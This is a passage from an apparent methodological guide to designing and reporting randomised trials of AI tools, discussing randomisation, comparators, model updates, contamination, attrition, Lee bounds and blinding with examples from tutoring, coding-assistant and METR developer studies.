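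Participants should agree to take part, complete any baseline test and, in a task-level trial, describe each task before they learn the assignment. Li and colleagues had instructors choose their outcome measures and write down their plans for AI before they learned their assignment. Instructors who already knew that their class was in the control arm might have planned less carefully.

Assigning classes creates a further problem, because students can make decisions after they know their arm. In Li and colleagues' trial, students in the AI classes could refuse to share their individual scores, and on average about 79% of a class agreed. Scores from control classes didn't need consent. If weaker students refused more often, the AI classes would look better than they were. The team also analysed class averages, which included everyone, and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared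 with 0.32 from individual scores. That difference is small relative to the standard errors, so refusals probably don't explain the result.

### Checking balance

A table of baseline characteristics lets readers compare the groups. For an AI trial, it should include earlier performance and AI experience. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* advises against testing baseline differences for significance, since in a randomised trial any such difference is due to chance. That holds only if nobody interfered with the assignment, so a very large imbalance is a reason to ask how the team made the assignments. If the imbalance is due to chance, the analyst can adjust for characteristics chosen in advance. Redrawing the assignments until the groups look balanced would reintroduce human choice.

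Exactly equal arms can be suspicious too. If a computer tosses a fair coin for each of 100 people, it produces exactly 50 in each arm only about 8% of the time. Hopewell and colleagues note that many trials have nearly equal arms although their authors mention no blocks or strata. Most likely the authors used them and didn't report it, but manipulating the assignment could produce the same balance.

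### What an adequate report contains

For the imaginary trial with 20 classes, one paragraph would be enough:

> We randomised classes instead of pupils because pupils in a class share devices and answers. All 20 teachers agreed to take part, and all 500 pupils sat the pre-test, before we assigned any class. We ranked the classes by average pre-test score and randomly assigned five of the top ten and five of the bottom ten to the AI group. A statistician with no other role in the trial drew the assignments once, in R 4.5.1 with seed 4127. The staff who recruited the schools could not see the assignments until the statistician sent them to every teacher on the same day. We planned for an intraclass correlation of 0.15 and observed 0.12, and our analysis accounts for the grouping of pupils in classes.

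A paper should also report any departure from the assignment plan. Li and colleagues disclosed that two instructors at one university had to be in opposite arms and then swap the next term. They also overlooked that one course had a separate graduate version, so they never randomised it and left it out of the analyses of learning and engagement.

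## What each group was given and what it used

Even when participants are properly randomized, what the result means depends on what each arm received and how much people used it. In AI trials, both can differ a lot from the plan, because some people in the AI arm ignore the tool, some in the control arm use ChatGPT anyway, and the developer may change the model partway through.

### Describing the AI

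Readers need a fuller description of a treatment than "Participants had access to ChatGPT." They need the exact model version, the dates of use, the reasoning mode and any other settings that affect the model's answers, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything).

The system prompt can greatly change the treatment. Gregory Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor for an introductory physics course at Harvard. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, they instructed it to keep its answers to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the solution. An ordinary chatbot will probably give the answer to a student who asks for it.

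*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes its trial fairly fully. In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina replied to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Between September and November 2025, people in the AI arm used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a chat window on the task page. The assistant already had the report that participants needed to analyse, and an appendix describes its system prompt. Before the task, the AI arm got a brief tutorial with an unrelated practice exercise, which 77% completed. The team designed the whole experiment to take 20 minutes and set a limit of an hour.

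Changing any of these details could have changed the result. Without the preloaded report, participants would have had to copy a figure and a table into the chat, which weaker users might have failed to do. The control arm might have caught up if participants had been given a week instead of an hour.

The effects of training and interface can also be confused with the effect of the AI. If only the AI arm gets lessons on how to approach the task, the trial tests the combined effect of the AI and the lessons. Cruces and colleagues kept their practice exercise simple so that it gave no hints about the real problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features disabled, since gains from a better layout could otherwise be credited to the AI.

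Authors should also state which safeguards were on. A trial can usefully measure either what the model could do for someone with its refusals switched off or what the public would get from the released product, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the risk.

### When the model changes during the trial

Suppose the translators' trial runs through March and April, and everyone in the AI arm uses the tool. In March the tool adds one page a day. On 1 April the developer replaces the model without telling anyone, and the tool then adds two pages a day. The comparison is still fair because both arms worked on the same dates, and the measured gap of 1.5 pages a day is an accurate average of the effect of access over the two months. But it is not the effect of either version, and it understates the effect of the version the firm can now buy.

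In this case the update only makes it less clear what the firm tested. An update causes bias when an analyst compares people who had different versions. If the fast translators took part in March and the slow ones in April, the tool would seem to help slow translators twice as much, although only the date made the difference. Developers may also give a new version to their heaviest users first, so comparing the two versions would mean comparing heavy users with lighter ones. Paskov and colleagues similarly distinguish an update partway through, which leaves the treatment ill-defined, from unequal exposure to the versions, which threatens the causal comparison.

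Updates also make it hard to measure learning. If the AI arm does better in week eight than in week one, people may have become more skilled with the tool, or the tool may have improved. The control arm's software can change too. If the translators' ordinary word processor gains an AI feature in April, the gap between the arms shrinks even though the tool under test is as good as before.

The best protection against the model changing during the experiment is to use a dated version that the developer has promised not to alter, and to record the version with every response. Such versions are usually available to programmers but not in consumer apps. A team that has to use a consumer app can at least send it the same test questions every week and keep the answers. If the model changes anyway, the report should give the date of the change and the results before and after it. A fixed version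 may be out of date by the time the results appear, but a result for an old model still seems better than a precise estimate for a mixture of models that nobody can identify.

### The same AI against different alternatives

To see how much the comparator matters, suppose translators with the tool average 11 pages a day, and the firm could have used any of four control arms. The figures are invented.

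| What the control arm has | Control arm's pages a day | Measured effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A printed dictionary only | 9 | +2 |
| Web search, as usual | 10 | +1 |
| Older translation software | 10.7 | +0.3 |
| Help from an experienced colleague | 11.5 | −0.5 |

The AI arm performs identically in every row. The relevant row depends on the decision. For a firm that already owns the older software, the relevant difference is 0.3 pages, and a headline of two extra pages would badly mislead it. In experiments on dangerous tasks, web search is usually the minimum comparator because a would-be attacker already has it.

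Authors need to describe the comparator as carefully as the AI. "Web search" is no longer a precise term, since search engines may show AI-written answers above their links. A control group that sees those answers is getting some AI help, but hiding them would leave the group with a worse tool than most people now use. "Usual practice" is also imprecise, because in many offices it now includes a chatbot. Two trials of the same model a year apart could therefore find different effects because the comparator had changed.

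### Two trials of AI tutoring

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. Researchers randomly assigned 1,328 first-year senior secondary students from nine schools, all of whom had expressed interest. The AI arm could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab over six weeks in June and July 2024. Students shared a computer in pairs and used Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, to practise English from the national curriculum. Teachers supplied an opening prompt and walked round the room to keep students on task.

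Students in both arms had their ordinary classes. The AI arm was also offered up to 18 additional hours of English, while the control arm got no extra lessons. Average attendance at the extra lessons was 72%, or about 13 hours.

Among the students who took the final test, the AI arm scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall than the control arm. But the test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the control students had little reason to study. The effect on English, the main outcome, was 0.24 standard deviations. The AI arm also gained 0.21 standard deviations on the schools' end-of-year English exam, which covered the whole year's material, so the benefit wasn't limited to the team's test.

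De Simone and colleagues equate the gains to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. The gains are the combined effect of a chatbot, a supervising teacher, prepared materials and up to 18 hours of extra study. The team attributes them to the programme as a whole and doubts that extra time with teachers can explain them, because human tutoring tends to have very small effects unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these sessions averaged 30 students.

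This argument has some force, but it relies on other studies with other students. Pairs of students working through good exercises on paper for 13 hours might also have learned a fair amount of English. An arm of such pairs, with the same teachers in the same rooms, would have settled the question, and De Simone and colleagues propose further arms to separate the effect of teaching time from that of the chatbot. The existing comparison is the right one for a ministry deciding whether to start an after-school programme, but it is much less useful to one that already runs such a programme and wants to know whether to add Copilot.

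Kestin and colleagues chose a much stronger comparator for their Harvard tutor. Their crossover trial had 194 physics students and covered two lessons in consecutive weeks. Half the students studied the first topic at home with the AI tutor while the other half attended class, and they swapped for the second topic. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback and short explanations. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught".

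The Gazette, citing the preprint, reported average scores on the test afterwards of 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 after the class. The starting average was about 2.75, so the gains were roughly 1.65 and 0.85 points. A later re-analysis, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), quotes the journal article's claim that the median gain with AI was more than double the gain in class. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, gives a median time of 49 minutes with the tutor, against 60 in class.

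Extra time therefore can't explain the Harvard result, though it might explain the Nigerian one. But the Harvard students who used the AI tutor also worked alone, at home and at their own speed, and the trial doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the AI. A self-paced worksheet with the same carefully prepared lesson might have produced part of the gain. The trial shows that students did better with this tutor than in a good class on two topics, but not that the tutor was better than the Nigerian one, because the two were compared with different alternatives.

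Other trials of tutoring have used more than one comparator. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials in which 281 medical students practised surgical skills with an AI tutor, with a human expert or in a control group. Having three arms lets readers see whether the AI matches an expert and whether either beats the control. One trial found no significant difference between AI and human tutors, and another found better performance with AI.

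A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills*, estimates the difference between AI and expert teaching at 0.00 on one performance score, with a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.10. On another score AI was ahead by 0.20, but about 80% of the weight in that estimate came from a trial with serious flaws. A difference of zero could be a good reason to use the AI here, because an expert surgeon's time is expensive. In a trial that compared AI with no teaching, the same result would suggest that the AI had failed to help.

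In some trials, both arms have the AI. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Pennsylvania trial in which all students learning the programming language Python had the same AI tutor. One arm got practice problems in a personalised order and the other in a fixed order. The trial can show whether personalised ordering helps, but not whether having an AI tutor helps. Students with the personalised order practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other arm.

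### From the effect of access to the effect of use

When some people in the AI arm don't use the AI, or some controls do, the intention-to-treat effect usually understates the effect of use. Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing:

effect of use = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

In the original translator trial, 80% of the AI arm and nobody in the control arm used the tool, so dividing the 0.8-page gap by 0.8 gives the true effect of one page. Suppose instead that five control translators, 10% of their arm, secretly use a similar tool, which trial researchers call contamination. The control average rises from 10 to 10.1 pages and the gap falls to 0.7. The difference in use also falls, from 80 to 70 percentage points, so dividing 0.7 by 0.7 again gives one page.

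The division works because random assignment gives both arms about the same share of people who would use AI in either arm and of people who would never use it. Those people's results don't depend on their arm, so they cancel out of the comparison. The whole gap comes from people who use AI only if they are in the AI arm. If they make up 70% of participants, the average gap is 70% of the effect on them, and dividing the gap by 0.7 gives that effect. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It applies only to those people and doesn't show what the tool would do for someone who refuses to use it.

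This reasoning requires several assumptions besides random assignment. Being assigned to the AI arm must affect people's work only through their use of AI. That fails if the AI arm also gets useful training, or if control participants resent their assignment and stop trying. There must be no participants who would use AI only if told not to. Participants must not pass on the benefits of AI to colleagues in the other arm, and any AI that control participants find for themselves must help about as much as the AI being tested.

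The result also depends on the definition of "use". The 33 guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. If only 25 of the 50 translators in the AI arm reached that threshold, and nobody in the control arm used the AI, the calculation would be 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 pages. That is too high because the 15 lighter users also contributed to the gap. A strict threshold can describe how people behaved, but the formula should count everyone who benefited from the AI.

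Cruces and colleagues report that 84% of the AI arm used the assistant during the task, and they estimate that 13% of the control arm used some AI of their own. Among less-educated participants, who gained more than the others, the shares were 81% and 11%, a difference of 70 percentage points. Access to the assistant raised this group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations, so the effect of use was 1.242 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.8 standard deviations.

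The paper reports only the effect of access, which was what the team wanted to know. The 1.8 estimate is less certain, mainly because nobody can be sure how many controls used AI. It would be about 1.5 if no controls used AI, and about 2.5 if 31% of less-educated controls did (31% is the share of all controls who left the task page at some point). The AI clearly helped a lot in every case. The assumption that the tools were equivalent is also doubtful, because control participants using an outside chatbot had to give it the business report, which the official assistant already had.

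De Simone and colleagues also estimated the gain per session attended, at 0.031 standard deviations. But they entered zero sessions for every control student, although monitors had found some control students in the AI sessions, especially in the first weeks, because some teachers were unwilling to turn them away. That would make the estimate per session too low. The team then used the estimate to predict a gain of about 2.2 standard deviations over a full school year of 36 weeks, with two sessions a week. This prediction assumes that later sessions help as much as early ones. The data were consistent with that assumption over six weeks, but they can't show whether students would keep improving at the same rate for a full year.

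### Looking for forbidden use

The 13% figure in the Argentine trial came from several kinds of monitoring. Cruces and colleagues told all participants not to consult outside sources, and the platform displayed a warning when someone left the task page. In the control arm, 31% of participants left the page at least once, compared with 19% in the AI arm. The platform also saved a copy of each answer every minute.

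For controls who had left the page, the team searched these copies for direct signs of AI, such as emojis, bullet-point formatting or pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation, and found them for 6% of the control arm. It then looked for sudden jumps in word count as large as those of people in the AI arm who had used the assistant, and identified another 7%.

Saving the text every minute is a clever precaution because it is likely to catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer and then rewrites it. But a participant who read an answer on a phone and typed it out would never have left the page and would have escaped both checks. The checks can also raise false alarms, for example when someone drafts a reply in another program and pastes it in. The 13% is a reasonable estimate, but it could be too high or too low.

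Teams can also try to prevent forbidden use. The 33 guidelines mention browser extensions, activity logs, screen recordings and technical restrictions on access. In a supervised laboratory, staff can control the computers and watch for phones. At home, none of this stops a participant with a second device. Offering the control group access to the AI after the trial may reduce the temptation and is fairer to them. In the Argentine trial, 62% of the control group wanted to see the assistant afterwards.

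Whatever the method, the report should give the estimated share of participants in each arm who used AI and explain how the team estimated it. A statement such as "We instructed control participants not to use AI" describes only the instruction, so readers have no estimate of use to put into the formula.

### Three company experiments on a coding assistant

In workplaces, low take-up can be a bigger problem than forbidden use. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments that firms ran to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as developers typed. The outcome in the table is the number of pull requests, or sets of code changes that a developer submits for review.

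| Firm | Developers and period of the trial | Take-up and access | Effect of use on weekly pull requests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746; September 2022 to April 2023 | 8.5% of the AI arm signed up in the first two weeks; 42.5% had done so after two reminders in February | +27% (2 to 53) |
| Accenture | 320; July to December 2023 | Take-up levelled off above 60% after training and encouragement from managers; controls got access in December | +18% (−19 to 55) |
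| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054; September to October 2023 | Every team got access within about six weeks, in random order | +54% (−30 to 138) |

Microsoft ended its trial earlier than planned because developers in the control arm had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. Much of the AI arm had finally tried Copilot after the reminders only shortly before, so use differed widely between the arms for only a short time. By January 2024, 64% of the former control arm had adopted Copilot, compared with 75.6% of the AI arm. The manufacturer gave teams access in random order, but there were only a few weeks when some teams had Copilot and others didn't.

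Accenture had also started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants, and Microsoft didn't keep complete records of who used Copilot. The estimated effect, which relies on assumptions about the missing records, was −39%, but the interval runs from below −100% to +33%, so the estimate is nearly uninformative.

Cui and colleagues combine the three main experiments and estimate that using Copilot increased pull requests by 26% (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6 to 46%). Adding the abandoned trial reduces the estimate to 21%. The effect of access was much smaller. At Microsoft and Accenture, in the weeks before controls got Copilot, developers in the AI arm submitted 4.7% more pull requests than controls (interval −2 to 12%).

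The Microsoft results show why these figures are so far apart. Over the first 29 weeks, the effect of access was 3.9% (standard error 3.8) and the effect of use was 22% (standard error 22). The ratio of the two implies that use differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average. Dividing the effect of access by that small difference enlarges both the estimate and its standard error, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence of an effect.

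Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks in which the arms differed most in their use of Copilot, which makes their estimate of 26% more precise. This is sensible because weeks with almost no difference in use contain little information about Copilot's effect. But without the weights, the combined estimate is 19% and its interval includes zero. The 26% also mainly describes Copilot as it was in the heavily weighted weeks, such as March 2023 at Microsoft, and Cui and colleagues think the product probably received updates during the experiments. They count anyone who tried Copilot as a user from then on, so they estimate the effect of starting to use it, including for people who soon stopped.

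A manager who bought licences and sent one email would have been wrong to expect 26% more output. Cui and colleagues argue that, because adoption is rising quickly across the industry, the effect of use may be the better guide to what firms can expect later. That seems fair, but it relies on a forecast about adoption, and readers can judge it only if the report gives the effect of offering the tool, the effect of using it, and the take-up rate that links the two.

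## Who joined, who left and who was analysed

An estimate of AI's effect describes only the people whose results the researchers analysed. The flow diagram shows how everyone invited to the trial was narrowed down to that group, and why the others left.

### From invitation to analysis

The Argentine trial, in which adults answered a business email with or without an AI assistant, has fairly complete counts. Cruces and colleagues recruited through three survey companies and report these numbers:

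| Stage | People | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 74,449 | |
| Entered the platform | 3,002 | Did not respond |
| Used a computer | 2,445 | Came on another device, such as a phone |
| Consented | 1,858 | Did not agree to take part |
| Answered the background questions | 1,802 | Stopped partway |
| Randomised | 1,795 | Did not meet the entry criteria |
| Finished | 1,188 | Left during the experiment |
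| Analysed | 1,174 | Unintelligible answers (10), AI assistant out of order (3), copied answer (1) |

Only 1.6% of the people invited are in the analysis. Nearly all the losses came before random assignment, so they can't favour either arm, but they do limit whom the result describes. Everyone in the trial had a computer, responded to survey invitations and was willing to write a business email for a chance of a gift card. The computer requirement excluded a somewhat larger share of less-educated people, who still make up 44% of the final sample. The trial can't show how much AI would help someone who does everything on a phone.

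Medical reports are often weakest on these early steps. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* covers 236 older reports that included a flow diagram. Of these, 98% gave the number of people randomised, but only 66% gave the number who had declined to take part. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* found that only about half of 133 trials in six major journals reported how many people had declined.

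Refusals deserve particular attention in AI trials, because people who rely on AI have a reason to avoid an experiment that might take it away. Many will ignore the invitation, so they aren't counted in the box for people assessed for eligibility, where the standard flow diagram starts. The version of the *CONSORT 2010 statement* for pilot trials also mentions the number of people approached, and AI trials of any size would do well to report it.

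### Losses after random assignment

People who leave after being assigned to an arm can bias the comparison itself. Suppose the translators' trial starts with 25 fast and 25 slow people in each arm, and everyone in the AI arm uses the tool. If everyone stays, the AI arm averages 11 pages a day and the control arm averages 10. But if ten slow translators leave the control arm because they resent working without the tool, the remaining control translators average 10.5 pages, and the measured effect falls from one page to half a page. If ten fast translators had left instead, the measured effect would have risen to 1.5 pages.

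Equal losses can distort the result as much as unequal ones. If ten slow translators leave the control arm and ten fast ones leave the AI arm, both arms average 10.5 pages and the measured effect disappears, although each arm lost 20% of its people. Readers need to know who left and why, as well as how many. Hopewell and colleagues also want authors to give, for each outcome, the number of people in each arm with data at each time point. For example, many students in a trial of AI tutoring may sit the first test but miss a second one three months later.

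In the Argentine trial, 612 of the 922 people in the control arm (66%) reached the analysis, compared with 562 of the 873 in the AI arm (64%). The gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.37). Cruces and colleagues also compared the arms on age, gender, education and work, and found them similar among everyone randomised and among those who finished. This makes a serious bias unlikely, though people who gave up could still have differed in something the team did not measure, such as patience.

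The analysis is missing about a third of the people randomised, which is a large share. Cruces and colleagues cite a usual attrition range of 15% to somewhat above 30% for online survey experiments, and they attribute their losses to the demanding task. Their main estimates don't fully meet the definition of intention-to-treat, the label they use, because they leave out everyone without a usable answer. They do keep everyone analysed in the assigned arm.

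The flow table also combines the two arms after random assignment, so it doesn't show which arm the 14 late exclusions came from. This matters most for the three submissions made while the assistant wasn't working. If a team removes people from the AI arm because of a breakdown, it should also remove the control participants from the same days. Removing three people can hardly affect a result based on 1,174, but after a longer breakdown the choice of whom to remove could affect it.

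### Lee bounds

When one arm loses more people than the other, an analyst can calculate how much the missing people could have changed the result. The economist David Lee proposed a widely used method that gives lower and upper bounds for the effect.

Suppose there are 100 translators in each arm, and 90 in the AI arm and 80 in the control arm finish the trial. The finishers average 11 pages a day with AI and 10 without, so the simple difference is one page. The method then works as follows:

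1. Assume that access to AI may keep some people in the trial but never drives out anyone who would have stayed without it. The 80 control finishers are then all people who would have finished in either arm.
2. Because chance formed the arms, the AI arm should also contain about 80 such people. Its other ten finishers stayed only because they had AI, and the people like them in the control arm have left.
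3. Nobody can tell which ten they are, so the analyst tries the extremes. Say that ten of the 90 finishers translate 15 pages a day, 70 translate 11 and ten translate 7. Without the ten fastest, the other 80 average 10.5 pages, and the lower bound for the effect is 0.5.
4. The analyst puts the ten fastest back and removes the ten slowest. The remaining 80 average 11.5 pages, which gives an upper bound of 1.5.

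The analyst trims a share of the finishers from the arm with fewer losses. That share is the difference between the two completion rates divided by the higher rate. Here it is (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.90, or about 11% of the AI arm's finishers. The bounds apply only to people who would finish whichever arm they were assigned to. They don't account for chance error, so a report should give a confidence interval that does.

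The assumption in the first step makes the range much narrower. Without it, the analyst could only fill in extreme values for everyone missing. If all translators produce between 7 and 15 pages a day, this would give a range of −0.4 to 2 pages for the effect.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why people leave. It fails if some people leave the AI arm because they dislike the chatbot and others leave the control arm because they want it. In the earlier example with ten losses from each arm, the completion rates are equal, so the method trims nobody and gives a single estimate of zero, which is wrong. A flow diagram that gives the reasons for leaving can show whether the assumption is plausible.

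Cruces and colleagues don't report bounds of this kind, but rough ones are easy to calculate. The largest gap in completion was among the more-educated participants, whose completion rate was 3.7 percentage points higher in the control arm. Calculating the bounds for this group means trimming about 6% of the control finishers and assuming that the assistant may have led some people to drop out but kept nobody in. If scores follow a bell curve, the bounds are about 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations, compared with the published 0.83, so uneven losses of this kind can't explain the benefit.

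### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's second experiment on software developers had losses both before and after random assignment. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say its data are an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity. Their main reason is that more developers were choosing not to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

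METR began the experiment in August 2025. The data cover 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Ten of the developers had also taken part in METR's early-2025 experiment, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

METR estimates that the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that the two groups may not differ.

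These estimates exclude the developers who refused to take part, and they also miss many tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, even though METR paid $50 an hour and the longer work would have earned $1,000 instead of $100.

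METR had paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and thinks the cut probably added to the problem. The two experiments are also harder to compare because the ten developers who returned were not a random selection of the original 16, and they chose new tasks for a third of the pay. Their results therefore do not establish that AI went from slowing them down in early 2025 to speeding them up in late 2025. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

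Other losses came after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the no-AI tasks that were taking longest, the remaining ones would have a shorter average time, and AI would look less useful than it was. METR judged this a smaller problem than the missing developers and the withheld tasks. Its post doesn't give the number of developers who declined or the number of tasks lost from each condition, so readers can't check that judgement from it.

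### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI for these developers. The developers who did not take part expected the most from AI, and participants withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If those expectations were even roughly right, including the missing people and tasks would increase the average benefit.

Suppose a translator has 20 documents, and the tool saves 10% of the time on 14 of them and 50% on the other six. The average saving is 22%. If the translator withholds those six from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%, which is correct for the 14 documents in the trial but less than half the average for all 20.

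The weak point in METR's argument is the assumption that AI helps more on the tasks where developers expect it to help more. In the early-2025 experiment, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The argument can hold even if their forecasts are inaccurate, as long as this assumption is true.

An outside analysis gives this some support. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data, which include developers' forecasts of how long each task would take with and without AI. Developers made these forecasts before random assignment. TFD estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across all the data, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

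This pattern is weak evidence for METR's argument. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly to get a larger difference, and reports no confidence intervals. The cut-off also tends to pick out long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 50-minute task. The 12% and 5% may therefore partly reflect task length.

TFD also estimates what the result might have been without the losses. The calculation assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It gives the missing tasks the extra benefit found on the high-expectation tasks, and the missing developers the 25% saving estimated for the developer who gained most. This produces an estimated saving of about 20%. TFD says that the calculation can't truly correct for selection and that it deliberately uses values that favour large savings. The estimate is best read as illustrating how different the result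 could be under one set of guesses.

METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but "lower bound" is a little too strong, because some other problems could have made AI look either better or worse. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. AI looks too slow if they count all the waiting time and too fast if they leave out too much of it. Some developers also said that their code quality, or how much they tested and documented, differed between the two conditions. Even if every bias ran in the same direction, chance error would remain, and both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI slowed the developers down on the tasks they submitted.

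### New designs

METR listed six possible ways forward. Three of them keep random assignment:

- **Short, intensive experiments**, possibly with higher pay. More people may agree to give up AI for a few days than for months, although the result then describes only those few days.
- **Fixed tasks.** If the researchers choose the tasks, participants can't withhold the ones they would hate to do by hand. They can still refuse to join.
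- **Random assignment of developers instead of tasks.** Each person either has AI for everything or does without it entirely. METR expects this to reduce the selection of tasks but to make more developers refuse, and it would need more participants for the same precision.

The other three are questionnaires, data on how developers already use AI, and tests of what AI agents can do alone. They don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack a randomised control group.

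Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so a survey can lose even more people at the first step than an experiment does. METR's own staff, who know how wrong self-reports have been before, reported smaller gains than any other group.

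The survey asked about value because AI also changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so the time saved overstates the benefit. *Task Substitution and Uplift* separates the effects of AI on old tasks, on new tasks and on value, and shows that the three can differ substantially. This is another reason to report how participants selected their tasks, because a trial that includes only work people would have done anyway can find a different effect for the same tool than a trial that includes tasks like the dashboard.

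METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

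This design removes the main reasons for the earlier losses, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. Limiting active working time should also reduce the confusion about time spent waiting for an agent. However, the trial measures only how much more one model helps than another on a single task, not how much either helps compared with no AI. That limitation may be acceptable, since METR expects trials with a no-AI condition to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

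### A flow diagram for tasks

The standard CONSORT diagram counts people. When researchers randomise tasks, it needs to count both people and tasks, because either can go missing.

Suppose a firm asks 40 translators to join a trial, and ten refuse because they don't want to work without the tool. The other 30 have 600 documents due during the trial. They withhold 100 and submit 500, which the researchers randomise. The diagram should show all of these numbers above the split into two arms. Below the split, it might show the following counts.

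| | AI allowed | AI not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents randomised | 250 | 250 |
| Abandoned | 10 | 40 |
| Finished, but with no usable record of the time | 12 | 3 |
| Analysed | 228 | 207 |
| Analysed documents for which the translator used AI | 205 | 6 |
| Translators with at least one analysed document | 30 | 28 |

Translators used AI on six documents in the no-AI column, but those documents stay in that column because this is an intention-to-treat analysis. The last row shows that two translators finished no documents without AI, like the developer in METR's experiment. They have no unaided work to compare with their AI-assisted work, so they add little or nothing to an analysis that compares each translator's documents with one another. The report should also give the number of documents each translator contributed, because one person with 100 documents could dominate the result.

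The hardest figure to obtain is the number of withheld documents, here 100. Researchers can ask participants to list all their upcoming work before the trial starts and then note which items they submit. In open-source software, many planned tasks are already on public lists, so a team could compare the tasks developers submitted with those they left out. With even a rough count, readers could tell whether the trial covers most of the job or only the part people don't mind doing without AI.

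An analyst can also calculate Lee bounds for tasks. In this example, one bound leaves out the 21 documents that took longest among the 228 analysed in the AI column, and the other leaves out the 21 that took the least time. But the method assumes that allowing AI never causes the loss of a document that would otherwise have been analysed. That is doubtful here, because 12 documents in the AI column had no usable time record, compared with three in the other column.

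## Blinding, expectations and the grading of work

Knowing who has AI can change a trial's result. A participant may try harder, a supervisor may offer more help, and a grader may mark more generously. Blinding is meant to prevent this, and under CONSORT 2025, authors should state whom they blinded and how. "Double-blind" isn't enough, because readers can't tell which two groups it refers to among participants, staff, graders and analysts.

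### Blinding by role

Participants usually notice whether they have AI. A placebo chatbot that gives useless answers wouldn't fool anyone for long, and it would waste the control arm's time and make the real AI look better than it is. Blinding is more feasible when both arms have AI and only the model differs. The team can show both models in the same interface without their names, then ask participants at the end which one they think they had.

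Staff usually know the assignments too, since someone has to set up the AI and help people use it. In METR's first trial of software developers, staff watched some screen recordings and emailed tips on using the AI tool, but gave no equivalent help for tasks without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A team can limit such differences with written scripts and equal numbers of check-in calls. Staff can also decide whether to exclude a piece of work without seeing which arm it came from.

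Graders are usually the easiest to blind. A coordinator replaces names with random codes, removes chat logs and file details, and shuffles the work from both arms together. The wet-laboratory trial with novices used blinded assessment. Some judgements can't be blinded. METR hired people to label what developers were doing in the recordings, and they had to see when a developer was using AI because the labels included prompting an AI and waiting for its output. The main result didn't depend on those labels.

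Analysts can work with arms labeled A and B, or with scrambled assignments, until they have settled all exclusions and methods. Records of AI use have to stay in a separate file because they reveal the arm. Blinding analysts is worthwhile because reasonable methods can give very different answers. In METR's trial, a simple comparison of average times shows tasks taking 34% longer with AI, while the main analysis, which adjusts for task difficulty, shows 19%. An analyst who sees both numbers before choosing a method may prefer the more striking one, although METR led with the smaller.

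### Expectations as bias or as part of real use

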